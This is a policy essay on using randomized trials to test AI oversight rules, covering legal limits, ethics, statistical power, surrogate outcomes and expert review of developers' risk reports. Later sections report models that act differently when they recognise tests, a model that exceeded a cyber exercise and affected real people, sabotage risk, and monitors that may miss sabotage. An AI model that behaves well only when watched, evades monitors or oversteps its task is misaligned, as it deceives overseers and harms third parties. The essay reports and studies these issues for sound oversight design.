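Agencies can also avoid bad news by choosing what counts as success. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires American federal agencies to set goals and to measure and report their results. Ho and colleagues cite critics who observed that agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet.

The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023, but took 218. Its target for 2025 was 215 days. The agency may have lacked the staff to do better, and setting a realistic target is not dishonest. But if it took 215 days, it would report success even though claimants were waiting 51 days longer than the 2023 target. The agency's plan also relied on automation to process claims faster, but included little about how it would measure the accuracy of the automated tools. Speed is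 easier to measure than wrong decisions, and an agency that reports only on speed has a reason to accept more wrong decisions.

AI developers who write their own safety frameworks have the same incentive. A company that promises to repair "critical" flaws before release can keep its promise by classifying fewer flaws as critical. An outside body should therefore set the definition of "critical" before any results arrive, and keep using it to count flaws even if the company later adopts a different one.

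A later law, the Evidence Act of 2018, requires agencies to publish plans for evaluating their programmes, but these plans have also left out some of the most consequential AI systems. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers. Its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI. A lack of money partly explains such omissions. Ho and colleagues report that the Treasury, with over 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation.

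### Getting a result adopted

Good results often go unused even where nobody opposes them. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials 30 American cities had run with a nudge unit. The cities later adopted the tested nudge after only 27% of the trials. Strong evidence did not make adoption much more likely. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had changed a letter or message the city was already sending. A city that had to create a new mailing for the trial usually dropped it when the trial ended.

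A trial that nobody will act on has little value, and a regulator can estimate how much is at stake beforehand. Suppose an audit rule costs $10 million a year, and there is a 60% chance that it works and brings benefits of $30 million, and a 40% chance that it does nothing. Adopting it without a trial has an expected net benefit of

0.6 × 30 − 10 = $8 million a year

If a trial could show for certain whether the rule works, and the government would drop the rule if it didn't, the expected net benefit would be 0.6 × (30 − 10) = $12 million a year. Without the trial it is $8 million, so the information is worth up to $4 million a year. If the legislature would keep the rule whatever the result, the trial has no value for that decision.

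Underhill proposes that governments commit in advance to how they will act on each result. In the trial of auditors for customer-service agents described earlier, the regulator could announce before the lottery that it will assign auditors to all vendors if assignment halves serious failures, and leave the choice to vendors if the trial rules out any worthwhile reduction. It would also need a plan for an unclear result, such as enlarging the trial once and then deciding by a fixed date.

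The regulator should schedule the final report before the vote on renewing the audit rule, and have its own staff run the lottery with the software a permanent scheme would use. If assignment works, the staff can extend it to the remaining vendors by changing a setting instead of building a new system after the researchers leave.

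## Legal, ethical and practical limits on randomizing oversight

A regulator with staff who can run a lottery still needs the legal power to treat similar companies differently, a good justification to give those who lose the draw, and data that companies may prefer not to share.

### The case for routine trials

Abramowicz and colleagues want governments to test rules by lottery routinely. Once agencies had some experience, each new rule would come with a "randomization impact statement". If the agency had run a trial, the statement would describe the design, summarise the results, including other researchers' analyses, and explain why the results support the rule. If it had not, the agency would have to justify that by showing that the rule is trivial, the evidence is already overwhelming, the need is urgent, or no trial could be informative. Courts would review this justification as they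 review an agency's other explanations.

Legislatures could go further and write laws whose content depends on a trial's result. Abramowicz (2008), in *Randomized Legal Experimentation*, argues that such laws may be easier to pass than other reforms, because each side may expect the trial to prove it right. Congress came close to doing this in 2003, when it required randomized tests of Medicare programmes for chronically ill patients and left administrators to act on the results.

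A single cutoff would be a poor way to decide whether to expand a rule after a trial. Suppose a law extends random assignment of auditors to every vendor if a trial shows that it cuts serious failures by at least 3 percentage points. If the true effect is exactly 3 points, the estimate will fall short about half the time. The law could instead extend random assignment if the estimate is above 3 points, drop it if the estimate is below 1, and require a vote in between. Vendors who dislike random assignment would also have a reason to make it look useless, for instance by delaying repairs until the trial ends.

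Abramowicz and colleagues accept that legal trials have problems that drug trials avoid. Companies know which rule applies to them, and if they know it is temporary, they may wait for it to end. For example, a developer could postpone a release until a testing requirement expires after six months. A longer trial makes waiting harder but prolongs the unequal treatment, so they recommend the shortest period that gives representative results. They would also make participation compulsory, because volunteers differ from those who don't volunteer.

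*Randomizing Regulation*, a summary of the proposal by its proponents in The Regulatory Review, suggests repealing parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs corporate accounting, for randomly chosen companies. According to the article, the standards of judicial review at the time posed no problem for agencies testing rules on their own initiative.

### The fee trial that a court struck down

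That confidence looks misplaced after the D.C. Circuit's decision in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). The dispute was over stock exchange fees. Most exchanges charge the broker who accepts a posted offer up to 30 cents per 100 shares and pass much of that to the broker who posted it, as a rebate. Critics say rebates tempt brokers to send orders where the broker earns most, even if the customer gets a worse deal. Defenders say rebates attract better prices.

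To find out who was right, the SEC planned to pick 1,460 stocks at random and divide them into two groups of 730. In one group, the maximum fee would fall to 10 cents per 100 shares. In the other, the maximum fee would stay the same, but exchanges could not pay rebates. All other stocks would form the comparison group.

Several exchanges sued and won. The SEC had relied on its general power to make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the securities law. The D.C. Circuit held that this power did not cover a rule that imposed costly and unequal requirements just to learn whether there was a problem worth regulating. The SEC had taken no position on whether the fees were harmful and had not said what it would do with the results.

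Judge Pillard agreed with the outcome but thought the case was closer. In the concurring opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Pillard wrote that the SEC "assuredly" has the power to run pilots that help it solve identified problems. The SEC had studied the issue for almost ten years, but it had not stated a problem, offered a hypothesis that the data could prove or disprove, or explained what might follow. The SEC had said it needed to keep an open mind, but Pillard answered that "developing a testable hypothesis does not equate to prejudgment".

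The judges also left some doubt about how explicit a statute must be. The majority contrasted the fee trial with an earlier SEC experiment on the smallest steps by which share prices can move, and accepted that Congress had ordered that earlier experiment. According to Pillard, Congress had asked only for a study, and the SEC ran the experiment under its own authority.

The SEC later cut the cap to 10 cents per 100 shares for every stock priced at a dollar or more, without first testing the change in a trial. In *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the cut and noted that agencies have no general duty to conduct their own empirical studies. The two cases differed because the SEC had since decided to shrink the price steps, which required a lower cap, and had gathered newer research. Even so, the SEC could lawfully impose the lower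 cap on the whole market after failing to get permission to try it on 730 stocks.

Whether a company supports a trial can depend on the alternative. The trading firm Citadel Securities supported the exchanges' challenge to the fee trial. But in April 2026, in its *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026), it asked for a pilot with test and control groups before the SEC applied smaller price steps across the market.

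A legislature that wants trials of AI oversight should therefore write the power to run them into the statute. The wording below is an invented example for the auditor trial described earlier.

| What the SEC's trial lacked | What an AI statute could say |
|---|---|
| Clear authority to impose duties in order to learn | The regulator may assign different audit duties to vendors by lottery |
| An identified problem | Vendors who choose their own auditors may receive lenient reports |
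| A testable hypothesis | Auditors whom the regulator assigns will miss fewer serious flaws |
| A use for the result | The regulator will decide by a fixed date whether to extend assignment to all vendors |
| A justification for the burden | No vendor takes part for more than a year, and a common fund pays the extra cost |

The statute should also require vendors in both groups to hand over the same records, because vendors in the comparison group have no other reason to cooperate.

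Some trials require fewer legal changes. OSHA, for example, used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, without imposing any new safety duty. An AI regulator with a similar inspection power would have a stronger legal basis for randomizing the order of its visits than for imposing a new duty on a random half of the industry.

### Equal treatment

Companies that are randomly assigned the heavier duty will ask why the law treats them differently from identical competitors. In the United States, the equal protection clause normally requires only a rational basis for such a difference, unless the law discriminates against a protected class such as a racial group. Abramowicz and colleagues cite *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973) as the leading case on experiments, in which Judge Friendly wrote that the clause does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting statewide.

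The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to what he called checkerboard statutes, such as a law that bans abortion only for women born in even years. A legislature that passes one as a compromise must rely on a principle for half the population and reject it for the other half. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a trial rests on a single principle, the need for information, which justifies how both groups are treated.

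This justification holds only while the lottery can produce information that somebody needs. New York removed a judge from office in 1982 for tossing a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day sentence, and nobody could learn anything about sentencing from a single toss. An audit lottery with no measure of harm, or with too few companies to detect a plausible effect, has the same weakness. The justification also no longer holds once the experiment's question has been answered.

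A trial that has a rational basis can still be unlawful for other reasons. In 1979 the US Supreme Court found that random stops of cars to check licences violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Inspectors sent to an AI company's offices by lottery would likewise need legal authority to enter. In Europe, a trial would have to satisfy the EU's principle of equal treatment, and American cases do not settle whether it would.

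### People who never agreed to take part

Medical trials normally require patients' informed consent, but Abramowicz and colleagues argue that randomized trials of laws usually need no consent, because a government that may impose a rule on everyone without asking may also impose it on a random half. Requiring consent would also distort which rules get tested. Drivers would volunteer to test a higher speed limit but not a lower one, and AI companies would volunteer only for lighter duties.

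The argument is convincing for the companies but weaker for the patients, benefit claimants and customers whom their products could harm, because a hospital's agreement does not count as consent from its patients. MacKay (2023), in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, points out that governments have a right to make law but also a duty to protect their residents. They must therefore take more care than private researchers to ensure that nobody in a trial gets an inferior policy. MacKay also wants risk assessments to cover bystanders as well as participants. In an AI audit, bystanders would include people who get bad advice from a chatbot and outside firms that an agent attacks.

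Withholding a protection is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about whether it works. If the regulator already has strong evidence that audits prevent serious harm, and enough auditors for everyone, it shouldn't leave half the vendors unaudited to get a more precise estimate. Because the uncertainty can also shrink during the trial, researchers should agree beforehand when an outside board will look at interim results and what would make it stop the trial. Medical researchers in Africa ended a trial of circumcision early when they found that it gave significant protection against HIV. A less drastic option is to change the odds of assignment. If assigned auditors are doing better halfway through, for example, 70% of the products still to enter the trial could get an assigned auditor instead of 50%.

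A trial also burdens the companies chosen for it. MacKay notes that a minor demand on each employer's staff can add up to a large harm. Two days of an engineer's time at each of 500 vendors is 1,000 working days. Competitors outside the trial may gain an advantage. The SEC's fee trial would have restricted exchanges but not other trading venues, which by the SEC's count handled 34% of volume. An AI trial should include close competitors in the lottery, pay participants' extra costs and end on a fixed date.

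MacKay would require a government to explain to the public, before an experiment starts, why it expects to finish the experiment, what the study adds to existing knowledge, and how policymakers could use the findings. The SEC might have kept its trial if it had explained the last point clearly.

### Three designs that are easier to defend

| Design | What the lottery decides | Main justification | Remaining objection |
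|---|---|---|---|
| Random phase-in | Who comes under the rule first | The regulator cannot reach everyone at once | People served by the last companies wait longest for protection |
| Random intensity | Who gets more than the legal minimum | Nobody loses an existing protection | The trial cannot show whether the minimum itself works |
| Trial under real uncertainty | Which of two versions each company gets | Nobody knows which version is better | One version may turn out to be worse |

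Phasing in oversight by lottery is fair when a regulator lacks the capacity to cover everyone at once. If it can inspect 40 hospitals a quarter and has 120 to visit, 80 must wait however it orders the visits, and a lottery stops well-connected hospitals from choosing their place in the queue. Governments already use lotteries to allocate some visas, housing and school places.

Randomizing the intensity of oversight is usually the safest choice for AI. For example, every vendor could receive the audit the law requires, and a randomly chosen half could also receive a second, deeper one. Randomizing between two forms of oversight is suitable when neither is obviously more protective, such as product testing by an in-house team or an outside one.

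### Sandboxes and real-world testing

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, often with guidance or relief from some penalties. Article 57 of the EU AI Act, as adopted, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A company that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. The EU changed several of the Act's dates in June 2026, so researchers need to confirm the current deadline and whether their chosen country has opened its sandbox.

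Article 60 also allows testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Under the Act as adopted, the authority must approve a plan, and the test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. With limited exceptions, the people involved must give informed consent. Researchers should ask for consent before randomizing, because otherwise people may refuse more often in one group than in the other.

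Neither route is an experiment by itself. Suppose 20 companies enter a sandbox and their rate of serious failures falls from 6% to 4%. The regulator's guidance may have helped, or everyone may have switched to a better model. If 40 eligible companies had applied and a lottery had picked the 20, the regulator could check the other 20 as well. If their rate fell from 6% to 4.5%, the estimated effect of the sandbox would be

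(4 − 6) − (4.5 − 6) = −0.5 percentage points

or a quarter of the apparent improvement. That would still be the effect of the whole package on companies that wanted to join. To test one oversight rule, the regulator would have to vary that rule at random among the companies inside, for instance by requiring a person to approve every decision at half of them. And because companies apply to a sandbox for its benefits, few will join to try out a stricter duty.

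### Contracts that forbid testing

Researchers often need a company's permission to test its system, in addition to meeting legal requirements. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up that offered a licence for its new platform to a prominent law school with its own experts in AI governance. The terms prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The start-up removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been standard wording that nobody had challenged before.

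An American federal agency should not accept such a clause for a high-stakes system. White House guidance from 2025 directs agencies to make sure their contracts let them test and assess the AI they buy. Federal purchasing rules also let an agency test a first example of an unproven product before committing to a full purchase. But the guidance does not cover private hospitals or universities, and a later administration could withdraw it.

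The right to test a product is only part of what a trial needs. A research agreement should also require the company to:

- accept the lottery's result
- provide complete logs from both groups, in the same format
- give notice of every model update
- let the researchers publish whatever they find.

The company could have 30 days to point out trade secrets, but no veto, because it could use one to bury unflattering results.

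### Who should run the trials

| Operator | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can assign duties and demand records, if the law allows | Judges its own policy, often with few evaluation staff |
| University | Has research methods and a reason to publish | Cannot compel a company to take part |
| Independent institute | Can keep permanent staff and secure systems for confidential data | Depends on whoever funds it |

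Putting an institute inside government does not make it independent. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute and refocused it on competitiveness and national security, after layoffs had threatened staffing at its parent agency, NIST. NIST's ARIA pilot, which compared testers with expert annotators, was supposed to lead to further rounds, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that these were going ahead.

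Governments and outside researchers have run field experiments together since at least 1970, in partnerships where each member can supply what the others lack. That year the American welfare department, two states and two private research organisations began testing a guaranteed income on almost 5,000 households in Seattle and Denver. For the Colorado trial of AI in benefit claims, a Stanford University laboratory worked with the state and federal labour departments.

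For AI oversight, the regulator should impose the duties and collect the records, while a university or institute runs the lottery, measures the outcomes and publishes the results. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest a specialised agency to run trials for the whole government, much as drug companies hire outside firms to run theirs. This would help small regulators that might need a trial only every few years and could not keep a team busy in between. Whoever runs the trial should have funding for all of it before it starts, and a right to publish that even the regulator cannot block, since an agency can be as reluctant as a company to release results that count against it.

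## Which AI safety claims can be tested by experiment

Even with clear legal powers, willing companies and enough money, a regulator could not test every claim about AI safety. A lottery can show whether benefit clerks catch a tool's mistakes, but it can't directly show whether a country's AI laws have made a catastrophe less likely. Most claims fall between these two.

### Six conditions for a direct test

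A trial can test a claim directly if it meets six conditions:

1. Someone can assign the intervention to some units and withhold it from others.
2. The outcome happens often enough to count.
3. Someone the company does not control can measure the outcome.
4. Each unit has its own outcome, so harm to one is not automatically harm to all.
5. People and AI systems behave in the trial as they do outside it.
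6. The results arrive before the system has changed too much for them to matter.

The condition that outcomes be separate is easy to overlook. Ten thousand customers of one model all use the same weights, so they don't provide ten thousand independent tests of whether it would sabotage its developer. And if one company's model helped somebody start a pandemic, people would fall ill everywhere, including in countries with stricter rules, so comparing those countries with the rest would show no benefit from the rules.

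| Claim | Assignable | Frequent | Independent measure | Separate outcomes | Same behaviour | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers at this agency catch most missing-document errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Auditors miss fewer flaws if the regulator assigns them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality gets staff to report more errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
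| Products have fewer serious flaws after release if outsiders red-team them | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Inspections prevent serious injuries at hospitals that use AI | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| This model would not sabotage its developer if it had the chance | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
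| This regime lowers the chance of a global catastrophe | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

These ratings are judgements, and a claim must be precise to be rated. Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for investigators to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone tries to certify such claims.

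*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Its example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but does not show that it can reason like a graduate in general.

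Breaking a broad safety claim into parts helps show which parts experiments can test. A licensing regime might prevent a catastrophe if developers give inspectors honest information, inspectors recognise a dangerous model, the developer holds it back, and nobody outside the regime releases an equally dangerous one. Blind exercises and trials can test how often inspectors recognise planted dangers and how developers respond to a bad report. Judging whether a foreign competitor would release a similar model requires other kinds of evidence.

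### How many units a rare harm requires

Imagine that 1 in 1,000 sites using an AI tool has a serious accident each year, and that a new rule would halve the rate. For 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, each arm needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000 sites

with a year of data from each. For rare harms, the formula reduces to about 47 divided by the yearly rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many sites.

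| Yearly rate without the rule | Units per arm to detect a halving | Expected harmful events in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 430 | 65 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 71 |

The number of harmful events a trial needs hardly changes from row to row. A trial of whether a rule halves the chance of a catastrophe would therefore need about 70 catastrophes, however many companies took part. With three frontier developers in each arm and a yearly catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000 per developer without the rule, the trial would take more than 15,000 years.

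Smaller effects are even harder to detect. If the rule cut the accident rate by 10% instead of half, each arm would need about 1.5 million sites.

Researchers can use fewer sites if they choose ones with a high accident rate, as OSHA did when it listed the most dangerous workplaces. They can also follow each site for longer, since 4,700 sites over ten years provide as many site-years as 47,000 over one. But after ten years, the AI tool would have little in common with the original.

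### What a clean record rules out

Developers often point to a clean record instead, in which testers tried a system many times and nothing went wrong. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

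By the statistical rule of three, a system that shows no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, ten million conversations would produce 100,000 failures. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

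The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations that matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR based its confidence partly on weeks of use without a major incident. Millions of ordinary conversations without incident are strong evidence that a model rarely misbehaves in such conversations. But if only 30 of them gave the model a real opportunity for sabotage, then by the rule of three it could still take as many as one such opportunity in ten.

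### A heart drug that improved the surrogate

When a harm is too rare to count, researchers usually rely on surrogate outcomes. Heart medicine provides the best-known warning about them.

People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress these beats, expecting the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. The researchers first gave patients a drug and checked that it reduced their extra beats, the surrogate for their risk of death. They then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to keep taking an active drug and 743 to take a placebo.

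Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). The extra beats predicted death, but the drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms.

The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter test for surrogates in 1989. A surrogate must predict the final outcome, and once its value is known, the treatment must give no further information about that outcome:

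P(final outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(final outcome | surrogate)

In CAST, this would mean that two patients with the same number of extra heartbeats had the same risk of death, even if only one took the drug. Their risks differed because the drug also affected survival in a way that was not reflected in the number of extra beats.

An AI audit could fail the same test. Suppose an unaudited developer has 10 open flaws and 5 incidents a year, and each flaw causes half an incident on average. An audit that reduces the flaws to 6 should reduce incidents to 3. But if engineers preparing for the audit spend less time watching live systems, and this causes 3 more incidents, an audited developer will have 6 incidents, 20% more than an unaudited one, despite having 40% fewer open flaws.

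Researchers need data on both the surrogate and the final outcome to check Prentice's criterion. They can collect both for frequent harms, such as an agent wrongly changing customers' accounts. A trial of audits could record unfixed flaws and wrong changes, and if the criterion held, later audit trials could record only the flaws. Using the same surrogate for a different intervention, such as an incident-reporting rule, would still be risky because the rule might affect accounts in some other way.

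Nobody can validate a surrogate measure for a catastrophe that has never happened. A regulator can still count near misses, such as models that escaped a test environment but did no damage, and argue that fewer escapes mean less danger. That may well be right, but a rule that reduces escapes might still not reduce the danger. Doctors correctly observed that people with fewer extra heartbeats lived longer, yet some drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats increased deaths.

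### Behaviour that changes under observation

Many American air-quality monitors measure particulate pollution only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite readings, which polluters could not plan around, to compare those days with the rest. Satellites recorded about 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that they helped arrange the improvement. The ground monitors therefore made the air look cleaner than it was.

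Inspectors of AI users can avoid this problem by sampling complete logs at random, including logs from days when no inspector came.

AI models pose a harder problem because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

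The effect could be modest or very large. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of them, then

rate in tests = (1 − r) × rate when the model does not suspect a test

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and only when it does not suspect a test, its misbehaviour rate in unsuspected situations depends on r, the share of tests it suspects. With r = 43%, that rate would be 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. With r = 99%, it would be 100%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

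A good result is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test, as a recent case shows. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised the test.

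An experiment could help settle that disagreement. Researchers could run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that closely resembles real work, and randomly assign each run to a version. If a newer model misbehaved more often in the realistic version, recognizing tests would explain at least part of its good record. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, since the model might recognize both versions as tests. No such experiment can safely give a model a real opportunity to do catastrophic damage, which is the situation that matters most.

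### A biology trial with 153 novices

Researchers can use a harmless virus to test much of the claim that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The participants then worked without guidance in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

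The primary outcome was completing three tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm they came from.

| Share who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks, result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| All three tasks, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
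| All three tasks, assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial found no significant benefit from AI on the main outcome, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power, the trial would have needed about 320 people per arm.

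Other results suggest some benefit. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks and estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. However, the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The models are also old. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and two newer models came out before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. More recent trials may have gone differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has strong biological safeguards partly because it has seen concerning results in trials of this kind (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His statement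 gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the change has been.

The 2025 trial is still useful because it measured what beginners can do with the internet alone. It also showed that experts had overestimated AI's effect when they predicted it would more than double the success rate. A safety case based on their forecasts would have overstated the danger from the models tested. But a safety case for current models could understate the danger if it relied on the trial.

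### What expert judgement can add

When no trial can test a claim, companies and governments rely on experts who examine many kinds of evidence. For example, METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those with goals their developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

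The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

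A count of incidents could not have explained why the risk is low. If the reason is good safeguards, the risk may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is limited capabilities, every improvement in the models weakens the case for safety. The review also points to a claim that can be tested. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from unpublished examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The company could test the monitoring by planting simulated sabotage in its own systems and having outsiders count how often the monitors raise an alarm.

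Expert judgement has its own weaknesses. The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. In an earlier case, Anthropic concluded that the risk from AI automating research was very low, largely because of a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

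Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily let readers check the result. METR studied the same subject again in the autumn with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also discloses that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are good.

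Another way to test reviewers' judgement is to score their predictions. Before a company runs a planted-sabotage exercise, reviewers could predict how many attempts its monitors will catch. Poor predictions would be a reason to doubt a reviewer's judgement about catastrophes, although a reviewer who predicts well may still be wrong about them. The forecasts for the biology trial show how wrong informed people can be.

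### Acting without trial evidence

Governments often have to decide on a rule before such evidence exists. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard can stop governments from gathering the evidence they need.

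Their first reason is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. Industries also have a motive to ask for more research, because it can delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to do this for years.

Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, commission outside risk assessments, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence.

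The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Bommasani and many of the same co-authors have since called for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers, all similar to items on Casper and colleagues' list. Bommasani's group also acknowledges that industries have misused demands for evidence, and wants governments to agree in advance how they will respond to particular findings. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

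Casper and colleagues are right that process rules should not wait for a trial of their effect on catastrophes, because no such trial is possible. They are less convincing in treating the downside of these rules as little more than extra paperwork. New York City's bias audits and the veterans' appeals reviews were process rules, and they gave officials false reassurance. Process rules are also the easiest to test. A government can require incident reports now, phase in the requirement by lottery, and measure whether companies report the events that matter.

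Substantive rules are harder to test by experiment. Suppose a rule that delays risky releases costs $100 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the rule is worth its cost if it cuts the chance by more than a tenth. If the chance is 0.01%, the rule would have to eliminate the danger to break even. People who disagree about that probability will disagree about the rule, and no trial can determine which probability is correct.

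Experiments can still rule out some proposals. If a rule depends on inspectors recognising dangerous models, and they catch only 5% of them in a realistic blind exercise, the rule is unlikely to cut the risk by a tenth unless the prospect of inspection makes developers more careful.
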